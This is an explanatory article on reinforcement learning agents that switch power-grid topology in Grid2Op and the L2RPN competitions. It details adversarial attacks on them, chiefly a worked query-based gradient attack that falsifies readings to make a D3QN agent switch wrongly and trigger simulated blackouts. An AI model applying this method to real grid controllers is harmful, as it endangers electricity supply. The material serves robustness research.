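# Attacks on reinforcement learning agents that switch power grid topology in Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

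## The simulated grid, the competitions and the agents

Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) is a series of competitions in which computer programs operate a simulated electricity transmission grid. RTE, which runs the French transmission network, launched the series in 2019 to find out whether reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, could help its control-room operators. A competing program, or agent, receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and may respond by changing how the lines connect at the substations. It succeeds if the grid stays up until the test ends. All editions since 2020 run on Grid2Op, an open-source Python package from RTE. Researchers have also used these simulated grids to attack trained agents, including some prize-winners, by falsifying the readings they receive or by cutting lines,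 to see how soon the grid fails.

### Why lines overload, and what switching can do about it

Current heats the wire it flows through. The heating grows with the square of the current (P = I²R, where I is the current and R the resistance of the wire), so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A hot overhead line expands and sags. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, the white paper for the 2020 competitions, attribute the North American blackout of 2003 to such sagging, which lets current jump from the line to the ground. Every line therefore has a thermal limit. The line loading, ρ (rho), is the current divided by that limit, and a line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

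Power spreads over every available path in a grid, and more of it takes the paths with low impedance (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance), so operators cannot send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. When a line drops out, its share moves to the remaining lines at once and may overload them. One remedy is redispatch, which means ordering some power stations to produce more and others less, but this costs money. A cheap alternative is to change the topology, meaning which pieces of the grid connect to which.

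An operator can do this by switching a line on or off, or by splitting a substation. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads (consumers of power) connect to metal bars called busbars. Each substation in the L2RPN grids has two. When everything is connected to the same busbar, the substation is a single electrical junction. Moving some of the connections to the other busbar splits it into two junctions with no direct link between them.

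In an invented example, two power stations feed a substation over one line each, the first with 60 megawatts and the second with 40. Two more lines, A and B, carry the combined 100 megawatts to a town. With all four lines on one busbar, A carries 70 megawatts because it has the lower resistance, and B carries 30. If A's limit is 65 megawatts, its loading is 1.08. Moving B and the second station's line to the other busbar leaves A connected only to the first station, so A's flow drops to 60 megawatts and its loading to 0.92, while B's flow rises to 40. Neither station changes its output. If A were paired with the second station and B with the first, B would have to carry 60 megawatts, which might exceed its limit.

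Choosing a topology is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with n connected elements and two busbars allows 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, which halves the count, and some of the remaining arrangements leave a generator or a load on a busbar with no line. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), gives the number of usable arrangements as 2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1), where m is the number of elements that are not lines. A substation with three lines, one generator and one load therefore has 16 − 3 = 13. The count roughly doubles with each extra element, so the substations with the most connections account for most of the actions. The 14-substation grid has between 150 and 178 busbar actions, depending on the version, while the 36-substation grid has 66,810,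 more than 65,000 of them at a single substation. Finding the best topology exactly is NP-hard, and operators mostly rely on experience, which leaves room for a program that learns to help.

### One step in Grid2Op

Each step begins with the observation, a long list of numbers that gives the output of every generator, the consumption of every load, the loading and on/off status of every line, and the busbar to which each element connects. It also includes counters for how long each line has been overloaded and how long the agent must wait before acting on it again. Grid2Op supplies the complete and correct state of the grid. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, note that agents in this field had only dealt with clean measurements, so their training did not reward them for doubting a reading.

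The agent then picks an action. By default, it may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, or do nothing. Some editions also allow redispatch, curtailment of wind and solar output, and the use of batteries. Before acting, the agent can call the function "simulate", which estimates the effect of a candidate action on the current grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' account of the NeurIPS 2020 competition, reports that all of the top ten teams in both tracks used this function. Most of those teams had trained an agent by reinforcement learning and used the simulation to choose among the actions that the agent rated best.

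After the agent acts, a power-flow simulator computes the resulting currents, load and generation take new values, and the agent receives the next observation. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, and the episode ends early, in a "game over", if a consumer or generator loses its connection.

At each step the agent receives a reward, a number it is trained to increase. The reward need not match the competition's score, and contestants could design their own. Baidu's winning team in 2020 simply rewarded survival. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with several grid operators on top of Grid2Op, uses a weighted sum of three terms: a bonus for each step survived, a term for spare line capacity that turns negative when lines overload, and a penalty for energy losses and costly redispatch.

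### Reinforcement learning in brief

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards whatever brings the most reward over the whole episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. One family of methods works through Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, so it satisfies

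Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that turns an observation into one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. The double dueling version, D3QN, estimates the worth of the state separately from the advantage of each action, and it separates choosing the next action from valuing it, which curbs a tendency to overestimate. The other family trains a policy network, which turns the observation directly into a probability for each action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm in van der Sar's survey, belongs here; it limits how far any one update can move the policy. Actor-critic methods train a policy network together with an estimate of value. For topology control both families end in a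 choice from a list of discrete actions. A modest change in the input can therefore swap first and second place on that list, and the agent then switches a different substation altogether.

### The competitions

The first contest ran in 2019 alongside the neural-network conference IJCNN, on a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines and on a predecessor of Grid2Op called pypownet. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) describes ten secret test scenarios of 288 to 864 steps (one to three days). At each step, every line below its limit earned 1 − ρ² points (the organisers' formula, rewritten in terms of the loading ρ). Reducing a line's loading from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore gained more than twice as many points as reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1. A game over reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero.

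The organisers also ran a do-nothing agent, and overloads appeared on the constrained lines in only 3% of steps. 100 people signed up, but only three teams finished all ten scenarios. On a larger batch of month-long scenarios, the winner still failed five times and the runner-up eleven times, even without attacks.

The second contest, at the WCCI congress in 2020, moved to a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines, added planned maintenance, and still allowed only topology actions. The survey gives the contest's time horizon as a year, but the test scenarios Pan and colleagues ran from it stop after 864 steps. The grid is about a third of a standard test case called IEEE 118, which has caused confusion in the literature. Pan and colleagues' results for the "118-bus" grid are for the 36-substation part.

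NeurIPS 2020 had two tracks, each with 24 test scenarios of one week, or 2,016 steps. The robustness track kept the 36 substations and added an opponent that cut lines every day. The adaptability track used all 118 substations and varied the share of renewable energy. Both allowed redispatch. The score for a scenario was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching the do-nothing agent, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for a further saving in operating cost. Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 and 51.06, and no team earned any of the 20 points for further savings. The organisers later admitted that the scale was harsh around zero, where an agent could lose up to 20 points over a few steps. Survival time is the steadier measure for comparing an agent before and after an attack.

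A plain expert system that tried 200 hand-picked actions in simulation took second place in the adaptability track. Its result is a useful check on how much learning contributed.

Later competitions changed the task. In 2021, agents could earn credit for raising an alarm before they failed. The 2022 competition, repeated in 2023, returned to a grid of 118 substations, with batteries and very little fossil generation. The 2022 winner was an agent modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. The second- and third-place teams used no learning in their final entries.

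### The agents that researchers attacked

Five names recur in the attack studies.

- KAIST won WCCI 2020; Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge*, describe it as an actor-critic agent.
- PARL is Baidu's double winner from NeurIPS 2020, where it competed as "rl_agent"; the name comes from Baidu's software framework.
- NANYANG took third place at WCCI 2020 and combines two separately trained agents.
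- D3QN agents form a type and do not come from one team; Pan and colleagues took theirs from RTE's public collection of baseline agents.
- The curriculum agent, published in 2023, extends the Huawei team's runner-up from the NeurIPS 2020 robustness track and raised its score from 46.89 to 49.12.

### Where such agents stand in 2025 and 2026

Keeping the small grid running is close to routine, partly because of a hand-written rule that keeps the agent idle while every line is below 95% of its limit. Marchesini and colleagues measured how much of a month-long episode, around 8,000 steps, standard algorithms survived. On 14 substations, with a choice of 50 topology actions, PPO survived 99% of the month with the rule and 74% without it. DQN survived 86% with the rule and 7% without it.

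Agents did worse on the larger grids. On 36 substations with maintenance and an opponent, the best combination of algorithm and rule survived 29% of the month, and the best results on the two 118-substation grids tested were 19% and 28%. These figures understate what a specialised agent can do, because Marchesini and colleagues tested off-the-shelf algorithms under a 48-hour limit on computing time. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues reports better results for purpose-built agents. A 2024 successor to the curriculum agent lasted an average of 1,436 steps, about five days, on the 118-substation grid, compared with 1,160 steps for its predecessor. A newer agent that learns by imitating simulated outcomes does better on that grid than the leading reinforcement learning agents.

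Much of the research in 2026 still uses the small grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) presents another AlphaZero-style agent, trained and tested on 14 substations with four-week scenarios. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) compares ways of presenting the network to the agent as a graph, also on the 14-substation grid. It lists action space design, safety and generalisation as challenges that the competitions brought out.

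Real transmission systems have hundreds to thousands of busbars, and their operators cannot move every element to every bar. Operators must also plan for the loss of any single component, whereas Grid2Op's opponent only samples such losses. The organisers of L2RPN envisage an assistant that recommends actions to a human operator, and failures in the simulator should be interpreted in that context.

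### False readings and line cuts

An attacker in these studies does one of two things. The first is to falsify the agent's observation by adding a perturbation, for instance a few per cent on some of the line flows. The true state of the grid stays the same, so the attack can do harm only by changing the agent's decisions. If line A in the earlier example carries 70 megawatts but reads 60, the agent sees no overload and leaves the substation alone. A do-nothing agent is immune to this attack because it ignores its readings, which makes it a good control. If an agent under attack fails sooner than the do-nothing agent would have in the same scenario, its own switching caused the earlier failure.

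The second is to cut a line. The observation is accurate but the grid is weaker, so any controller would perform somewhat worse, even one that never acts. It is hard to tell from such a study how much of the loss was unavoidable after the cut and how much a better response would have prevented.

The competitions prepared agents for only one of these, the cutting of power lines. The official page for the robustness track, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020*, disclosed the line-cutting opponent to contestants in advance and compared its actions to cyber-attacks. None of the editions in the survey tested agents on falsified readings.

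Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the agent's internal parameters, the numbers in its neural network set by training, and can work out which change will do the most harm. A black-box attacker, who lacks these parameters, can train a substitute agent, develop an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real target in the hope that it transfers. Pan and colleagues concede that white-box access may be unrealistic in practice and treat it as an upper bound on the attacker's strength. Their black-box attacker can still practise on the simulated grid.

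## How a wrong switching action ends in a simulated blackout

A falsified reading can lead an agent to switch something it should have left alone, or to do nothing when it should reduce the load on a line. The consequences depend on the physics of the grid and on a few Grid2Op rules that set how long a line may stay overloaded, how soon it can return to service, and which losses end the episode.

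### From a false reading to a wrong action, or to none

Van der Sar and colleagues note that the competition agents after 2019 stay idle until the loading of some line passes an activation threshold. If an agent applies the 95% threshold to falsified readings, an attacker who can change each loading by up to 10% of its value can make a line loaded to 105% read 94.5%, and the agent stays idle during a real overload. With a perturbation bound of 5%, the same line reads at least 99.75%, and the agent activates. The attacker can still delay the response by making a line at 99% read 94%, but cannot hide an overload from the agent.

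The attack can also raise readings. If it can change each reading by up to 10%, a line loaded at 87% can appear to be at 95.7%, which triggers the agent to act when the grid needs no intervention. Larger overloads remain visible, since a line at 120% still reads at least 108%, but the agent may choose the wrong action because it ranks its actions using the same falsified readings.

Missed actions do limited damage on their own: an agent kept from acting at all would last as long as the do-nothing agent.

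### What happens between two observations

After the agent chooses an action, Grid2Op follows a fixed sequence of steps, described in its documentation. It loads the next values for consumption and generation and checks that the generators can deliver the output that the plan and the agent's action require. It applies the switching action, along with any maintenance or line cut due at that step. A power-flow solver then computes the current on every line, and Grid2Op compares the currents with the lines' thermal limits.

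A line that has broken the overload rules trips, or disconnects automatically. Its power moves to the remaining lines, so the solver runs again, and the new currents may trip more lines. This repeats until no more lines trip or the grid fails. The agent receives its next observation only after the loop ends, so a cascade of several lines can begin and end before the agent can intervene.

### The overload rules

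Grid2Op has two automatic protections. One disconnects any line above its limit after a delay, and the other immediately disconnects a line far above its limit. The table compares Grid2Op's default values, from the *Parameters* page of its documentation, with the 2019 competition rules listed in *AI-Based Autonomous Line Flow Control via Topology Adjustment for Maximizing Time-Series ATCs* (2019).

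| Rule | Grid2Op default | 2019 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Time a line may stay overloaded | 2 steps (10 minutes) | 2 steps (10 minutes) |
| Loading above which a line trips at once | 200% | 150% |
| Wait before a tripped line can reconnect | 10 steps (50 minutes) | 10 steps (50 minutes) |
| Cooldown after the agent switches a line or substation | none | 15 minutes |

The cooldown is how long the agent must wait before changing the same line or substation again. Grid2Op sets it to zero by default, which turns it off. Experimenters can change every value in the table. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) kept the 2019 values for its agent on the 14-substation grid. Survival times from two studies are therefore comparable only if the settings match. The same agent under the same attack would fail sooner with a 150% threshold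 and a long cooldown than with the defaults.

The delayed protection keeps a counter for each line. The counter rises by one at each step the line is above its limit and resets to zero once the line is back within it. In Grid2Op's source code, a line trips when its counter exceeds the allowed number. With the default of two, the line trips on the third overloaded step in a row, so the agent sees the overload in two observations and has two chances to remove it.

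The counter measures how long a line has been overloaded, not how severely, so a line at 101% of its limit and a line at 199% can both stay overloaded for two steps before tripping. The count resets when the flow drops below the limit, so a line that spends two steps above it, one below, and two more above does not trip.

### A worked cascade

Three identical lines run side by side from a power station to a town that has no other supply. Each has a limit of 100 megawatts (the simulator compares currents in amperes, but megawatts keep the sums simple). Together they carry 240 megawatts, so each carries 80, or 80% of its limit. The grid needs no action, but a false reading leads the agent to open one of the lines.

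The other two lines now carry 120 megawatts each. At that step, minute 0, both are at 120% and both counters go to 1. If the agent doesn't relieve the overloads, the counters reach 2 at minute 5 and 3 at minute 10, when both lines trip in the same round. The solver runs again with no line connected to the town, and the episode ends.

The agent could have saved the grid by reconnecting the line after the observation at minute 0, which shows the overload, or after the one at minute 5. The action takes effect five minutes after the observation, so the later reconnection would have happened at minute 10. That is still in time because Grid2Op applies the action before it checks the limits. In both cases, all three lines would have returned to 80% and the counters to zero.

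With a cooldown of 15 minutes, the agent loses both chances, because it may not touch the line it has just opened until after the other two have tripped. No other switching can help, because two lines with a joint limit of 200 megawatts cannot carry 240. The single wrong action at minute 0 is therefore enough to cause the blackout, even if the attacker stops immediately and every later reading is correct.

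The threshold for an immediate trip matters when the lines are unequal. Suppose one of the two remaining lines has a limit of 125 megawatts. At 120 megawatts it is loaded to 96%, so its counter stays at zero. The weaker line trips alone at minute 10, leaving the stronger one to carry all 240 megawatts, or 192% of its limit. Under the 2019 rules, the stronger line trips in the same step and the town loses its supply. Under the default rules, it stays just below the 200% threshold and the agent has two more chances to act. If the agent reconnects the line it opened, this only delays the blackout, because that line would run at 120% and the one that tripped has to stay out of service for 50 minutes.

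A missed action leads to the same sequence, starting one stage later. If a false reading hides the overload on line A in the earlier two-line example and demand stays the same, A trips on its third overloaded step, and line B has to carry all 100 megawatts.

### What ends an episode

The overview page of Grid2Op's documentation and the description of the step sequence give these conditions for game over:

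- A load loses its connection to the grid.
- A generator loses its connection. The source code treats a battery in the same way if it is charging or discharging at the time.
- The grid splits into two or more separate parts, known as islands. The documentation reasons that production and consumption would most likely not balance within each part.
- The solver finds no solution to the power-flow equations.
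- The agent requests a change in generation or storage that the generators cannot follow, for example one that needs 110 megawatts of extra output within a step from generators that can add only 100.

The last condition applies to agents that may curtail renewable output or use batteries. A setting, off by default, can relax it by trimming the agent's request to what is feasible. An agent limited to topology actions can fail only through the other four conditions.

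On the 36-substation grid, the episode ends in a game over when any one of the 37 loads loses power, even if the rest of the grid is healthy. The 2019 rules allowed one power plant to trip without ending the scenario. Since version 1.11.0, Grid2Op has had an option to let an episode continue after the agent disconnects a load or generator. It is off by default, according to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op*.

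Some wrong actions end the episode without any overload. Suppose an agent moves a town and one of the lines that serve it to the second busbar of a substation. This is normally valid, but if that line is out for maintenance, the town loses its supply in the same step and the episode ends before the agent can correct the mistake.

### Why most changed actions do no harm

An attack can change the agent's choice without causing any damage. In the example with three equal lines, all in service, suppose the 240 megawatts come from two generators at the same substation, one producing 160 megawatts and the other 80. The agent can split this substation in several ways. If it puts the large generator on one busbar with two lines and the small generator on the other with the third line, every line still carries 80 megawatts. If it pairs the large generator with a single line, that line carries 160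 megawatts and the other two carry 40 each. The overloaded line trips, immediately under the 2019 rules and on the third step under the defaults. The large generator then has no connection to the grid, and the episode ends with the other two lines still in service at 40% of their limits.

The two splits differ only in which busbar one line connects to. An attack that switched the agent from doing nothing to the first split would count as a success if success were measured by changed actions, but it would not change the flows.

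Spare capacity is the most common reason a changed action does no harm. If the three lines carry 180 megawatts instead of 240, opening one leaves the other two at 90% of capacity. Marchesini and colleagues ranked switching actions by how long the grid survived in simulation when an agent used them. Most actions had a high survival rate, but the rate is an average, so an action that ranks well can still do harm on a grid that is close to its limits.

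The agent's own safeguards screen out further changes. A perturbation that changes how the agent ranks its actions has no effect while the activation threshold keeps the agent idle. An agent that simulates candidate actions before choosing one can also reject a substation split that would overload a line, provided the simulation starts from the true state of the grid. If the simulation starts from falsified readings, the agent may accept that split.

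Survival time is therefore a better measure of harm than the share of steps where an attack changes the action. Line loadings can also show damage that has not yet ended an episode.

### Why the harm can take hours to appear

Suppose the agent opens one of the three lines at three in the morning, when they carry only 150 megawatts. The loading of the other two rises from 50% to 75%, so a simulation of the next five minutes would show no problem. At eight o'clock, 60 steps after the mistake, demand passes 200 megawatts and overloads the two remaining lines. With all three lines in service, the grid could have carried 300 megawatts.

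During those five hours, the agent may repair the damage without identifying it as damage. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the KAIST agent follows a fixed rule that reconnects any disconnected line, and that most later agents adopted this rule. They also report that the PARL agent moves all elements back to their original busbars when the grid is in a safe state.

Marchesini and colleagues tested such a recovery rule in runs without attacks. On the 36-substation grid, PPO survived 29% of the month with the rule and 17% when it only stayed idle below the threshold. On the 14-substation grid, staying idle was better by two percentage points. Undoing old changes seems to matter more on a larger grid, though the comparison does not show how the rule affects mistakes caused by false readings.

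The agent can change only one substation per step, so accumulated mistakes take time to repair. If it has wrongly split three substations during a night of low demand, it needs three steps to restore them, but a line can stay overloaded for only two steps before it trips. Whether the agent survives may then depend on which substation it restores first.

The delay also makes individual failures hard to attribute to a particular perturbation. The perturbation at the moment of the game over may have had no influence on it, and the decisive one may have come dozens of steps earlier, when all lines appeared to be operating normally. The practical test is to run the same scenario twice from the same starting state, with and without the attack, and compare how long the grid lasts.

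### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op is designed for controls that a human operator could carry out, on a scale of minutes. The experiments in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration* used only quasi-steady-state power flows, as is usual, so each step is a snapshot in which the currents have already settled. These snapshots leave out the swings in voltage and generator speed that follow within seconds of a line opening. Grid2Op can accept a more detailed solver that models such changes over time. Its documentation describes the built-in tripping rules as an emulation for solvers that lack their own protections.

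These rules depend only on current, but real protection equipment also responds to other quantities. *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2024) examines the three tripping mechanisms in a 2012 protection standard and finds that a quasi-steady-state simulator can reproduce only one of them, overloads. The other two require some modelling of fast dynamics. The cascade software of Elia Group, a European grid operator, can also check distance protection, which trips a line according to the ratio of voltage to current at its end. If the user supplies no relay settings, the software checks only current overloads, as Grid2Op does. Grid2Op's developers mention protection against voltage violations only as a possible addition.

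Because of these omissions, a real grid could fail faster than the simulated one after the same wrong action. Other simplifications can make the simulated grid fail faster. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, while the simulator disconnects the line after a delay. Operators can also redispatch power stations or cut off some consumers, but an agent limited to topology actions can do neither.

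The cascade routine has also had bugs, and version 1.11.0 fixed two of them. According to its release notes, earlier versions could update the cooldowns incorrectly after a cascade of several rounds and could start a cascade at the first observation of an episode. Pan and colleagues ran their attacks in 2021, years before these fixes, so a rerun on a current version may not reproduce every episode exactly.

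## Small changes to the readings of a deep Q-network agent

Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, found that slightly falsified readings cut a D3QN agent's survival on an L2RPN grid from about 18 steps to about 5. Their black-box attacker sees every observation and can query the agent by submitting made-up readings and looking at the response. The attacker can therefore develop the perturbation on the target itself, without a substitute agent.

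### How queries produce a perturbation

The attacker looks for readings close to the true ones that move the agent's output as far as possible from its original output. If s is the true observation, s̃ the falsified one, and L(s̃) a loss that grows as the output moves away from the original, the task is to

maximise L(s̃), subject to |s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i,

where ε is the perturbation bound. The objective contains nothing about the grid. The attacker doesn't need to know which lines are close to their limits, and the action that replaces the original may turn out to be harmless. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) uses the same kind of objective, and proves that it is equivalent to an attack guided by the Q-values when the agent's policy is optimal. The proof gives no such assurance for a badly trained agent.

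To increase L, the attacker needs its gradient, which describes how L responds to a small change in each reading. Without the network's parameters, the attacker cannot calculate the gradient directly, but can estimate it by raising one reading by a small amount h, querying the agent, lowering the same reading by h, and querying again:

gᵢ ≈ [ L(s̃ + h·eᵢ) − L(s̃ − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change in reading i alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, had used this formula against image classifiers, where its cost was a serious obstacle. Two queries per input add up to 536,406 for a single gradient of a large image network. A grid observation is far smaller: 300 readings would take 600 queries. Chen, Arnold and colleagues needed about half a second of computing per step, and the simulated steps are five minutes apart.

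The attacker then changes all the readings together:

s̃ ← Π[ s̃ + α · sign(g) ].

Each reading goes up by the step size α if its gradient is positive and down by α if its gradient is negative. The projection Π moves any reading outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The attacker can repeat the estimate and the step several times. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a rough estimate is good enough.

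*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reuses the method with a 10% bound. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies a query-only version to an agent for a local distribution grid, with a bound of 0.1 and steps of 0.025, so four steps in the same direction reach the bound.

Although this method is called black-box, it needs a graded output from the agent, such as the Q-values behind its choice of action. Changing one reading by h will rarely change which action a D3QN agent picks, so an attacker who saw only the chosen action would measure a difference of zero for almost every reading. ZOO similarly assumes that an attacker on an image classifier sees a confidence score for every class. With those scores, ZOO performed about as well as a leading white-box attack. Keeping an agent's parameters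 secret therefore offers little protection if an outsider can query its Q-values freely.

### An example with two readings

Suppose an agent reads the loading of two lines, A at 0.80 and B at 0.60. It can wait, or it can split a substation, which would shift power from A to B. Its Q-values are

Q(wait) = 10 − 4A − B

Q(split) = 8.6 − A − 3B.

Waiting scores 6.2 and splitting scores 6.0, so the agent waits. The attacker, who does not know these formulas, uses L = Q(split) − Q(wait) as the loss. L starts at −0.2, and the agent switches to splitting once L rises above zero.

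With h = 0.01, the attacker first queries the agent with A at 0.81 and at 0.79. L is −0.17 and −0.23, so the gradient for A is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. Raising and then lowering B by 0.01 gives −0.22 and −0.18, so the gradient for B is −2. The attacker should therefore raise A and lower B. With a step size of 0.02 and a bound of 0.05, the attack proceeds as follows.

| Step | A | B | Q(wait) | Q(split) | L |
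|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.60 | 6.20 | 6.00 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 6.14 | 6.04 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 6.05 | 6.10 | +0.05 |

The third step would have taken the readings to 0.86 and 0.54, but the projection stops them at the bound. The agent now splits the substation, although the true loadings have not changed and neither line is close to its limit. An agent that stays idle below 95% loading would not have acted on the new ranking.

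Random noise is much less effective. If each reading moves by 0.05 in a random direction, only one of the four equally likely combinations, A up and B down, changes the choice. The advantage of a calculated perturbation grows with the number of readings. If there are 100 readings and each moves L by 1 per unit, some upwards and some downwards, an attacker who gets every sign right moves L by 100 × 0.05 = 5. Random errors mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.5. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the sign step, argues that neural networks are vulnerable because many tiny changes to the input can add up to one large change in the output.

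### The test on 200 samples

Chen, Arnold and colleagues used 200 samples to compare correct readings, readings with random noise, and readings under attack. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages, counting each step as five minutes.

| Readings | Mean reward | Mean survival (steps) | Survival in minutes | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 202.38 | 17.87 | 89 | 11.3 |
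| Random noise | 168.8 | 14.41 | 72 | 11.7 |
| Under attack | 42.14 | 4.86 | 24 | 8.7 |

The attack reduced survival by 73%, and the noise reduced it by 19%. If both had the same size limit, most of the attack's effect came from the direction of its changes.

The reward fell by 79% under attack, largely because an agent that fails early has fewer steps in which to earn reward. The lower reward per step may also result partly from short episodes. Chen, Arnold and colleagues cite the paper on the 2019 competition by Marot and colleagues, in which a step with a failed power flow scores zero. One such step lowers the average more in an episode of 5 steps than in one of 18. Leaving out one step per episode gives 12.0 points per step with correct readings and 10.9 under attack, a much smaller difference than when all steps are counted.

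The episodes lasted an average of 4.86 steps. Under Grid2Op's default rules, a line with a moderate overload trips on the third overloaded step, so if such overloads caused the failures, the decisive switch must usually have happened within the first three steps. A switch that cut off a load or generator outright could have come later.

The spread of 495.1 that the results give around the mean of 14.41 steps for random noise cannot be right as printed. Survival times cannot be negative, so 200 episodes with that mean would vary most if 199 lasted zero steps and one lasted 2,882. The standard deviation would then be only about 204.

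The figure would make sense as a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation would then be about 22 steps, and at least one episode must have lasted 49 steps or more. Most would have been short, with a few long ones raising the average.

If that reading is correct, and survival varied about as much in the other two conditions, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 2.2 steps. The 13 steps lost to the attack are almost six standard errors, so the damage from the attack is well supported. The 3.5 steps lost to random noise are only 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

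### Nearly equal Q-values

Chen, Arnold and colleagues describe the Q-values of the agent's top actions as "very similar". *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) calls the difference between the best and second-best values the action gap, and shows that when it is small, a slight error in the values can make an agent pick the wrong action. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) notes that a deep Q-network's choice involves no chance, so the network takes the action with the highest value, however small its lead.

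In the two-line example, the gap is 0.2, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.05 × (3 + 2) = 0.25. The attack would have failed with a gap of 0.3. In general, if the Q-values respond roughly linearly, the attacker can reverse the ranking of two actions when the gap between them is smaller than ε times the sum of the gradients' sizes. Adding 1,000 to both formulas would not affect the attack, because the gap would stay the same. For the same reason, a perturbation that lowers every action's value equally does not change the agent's choice, even if it makes the whole grid look worse.

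The gaps between actions' Q-values are likely to be small in this task. A Q-value adds up rewards over many five-minute steps, and a single switching action often affects only a few of those rewards, particularly if the agent can soon undo it. Many substation splits also barely change the power flows. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that larger gaps may be crucial for systems that act at a fine time scale, where each decision contributes little to the total reward.

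If two actions have almost the same value, an agent tricked into taking the second-best one should lose almost nothing. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts as well as possible after the current step. An attack at every step prevents the agent from doing so, and the losses add up, but five tiny losses still make a small total. In a toy problem from Bellemare and colleagues, always choosing the worse of two actions loses less than twice as much value as choosing it once.

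The survival times therefore need another explanation. Either the attack made the agent choose actions with much lower Q-values, or the Q-values were wrong and some of the actions that the agent rated as nearly equal were disastrous. Both may have happened. Errors in the Q-values would also explain why the agent did so badly with correct readings.

### A weak agent to begin with

An agent that survives 17.87 steps keeps the grid running for about an hour and a half, while the shortest test scenario in the 2019 competition lasted a full day.

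Chen, Arnold and colleagues do not name the grid they used, but the rewards suggest it was the 14-substation grid. If the reward was the 2019 competition score, each line could earn at most one point per step. An average of 11.3 points would then be reasonable for that grid's 20 lines. On the 36-substation grid, which has 59 lines, the same average would mean that lines were typically loaded to about 90% of their limits, which is hard to believe.

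On the 14-substation grid, other agents last far longer. *Learning to Run Power Networks* reports these averages for episodes of up to 8,064 steps:

| Agent | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 89 |
| Do-nothing agent | 847 |
| PPO with topology actions | 3,250 |
| PPO with several refinements ("Rainbow") | 7,403 |
| Best AlphaZero-style agent | 7,937 |

Even the plain DQN, by far the worst of these, survived five times as long as the agent that Chen, Arnold and colleagues attacked, and the do-nothing agent survived 47 times as long. Van der Sar and colleagues found a similar order on this grid without an opponent, with the do-nothing agent surviving 20.9% of the steps and a PPO baseline surviving 87%. Differences in scenarios and settings make the exact ratios unreliable but are unlikely to explain a factor of 47.

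A D3QN agent does not necessarily perform this poorly. L2RPN Baselines provides ready-made example code for one, *DoubleDuelingDQN*, but its documentation warns users not to expect state-of-the-art results. Chen, Arnold and colleagues do not say whether they used that code.

The most likely reason for the short episodes is the agent's own switching. Marot and colleagues describe doing nothing as "much better" than taking random actions. In 50 month-long scenarios, they found no overloads between two and five in the morning, and most occurred during the daytime and evening peaks on weekdays. A grid left alone should therefore get through most 90-minute periods without trouble. An agent that loses the grid within 90 minutes is probably doing harm even when every reading is correct.

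This limits what the experiment shows about better agents. The attack made an already failing controller fail sooner. The test also had no do-nothing agent as a control. If such an agent would have outlasted the D3QN, an attack that stopped the D3QN from acting would have kept the grid running longer.

### The missing perturbation bound

The paper does not state a bound on the changes to the readings in its L2RPN experiment. It gives ε = 0.05 only in the caption to its other experiment, an attack on an agent that regulates voltage. Both experiments may have used the same value, but nothing in the results confirms it. The 73% drop in survival, from 17.87 to 4.86 steps, therefore cannot be attributed to changes of 5% or compared with results from other studies that state a bound of 5% or 10%.

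Even if ε were confirmed to be 0.05, the size of the false readings would be unclear because it depends on the units of ε. If ε is a fraction of each reading, a flow of 70 megawatts could appear as anything from 66.5 to 73.5 megawatts. If it is an absolute limit on the raw reading, the same flow could change by only 0.05 megawatts, or less than 0.1%, while a line loading of 0.80 could change by just over 6%. Agents also often receive scaled inputs. L2RPN Baselines lets users rescale each reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ε of 0.05 would be a twentieth of the reading's original standard deviation. For a line whose flow has a standard deviation of 20 megawatts, this is 1 megawatt.
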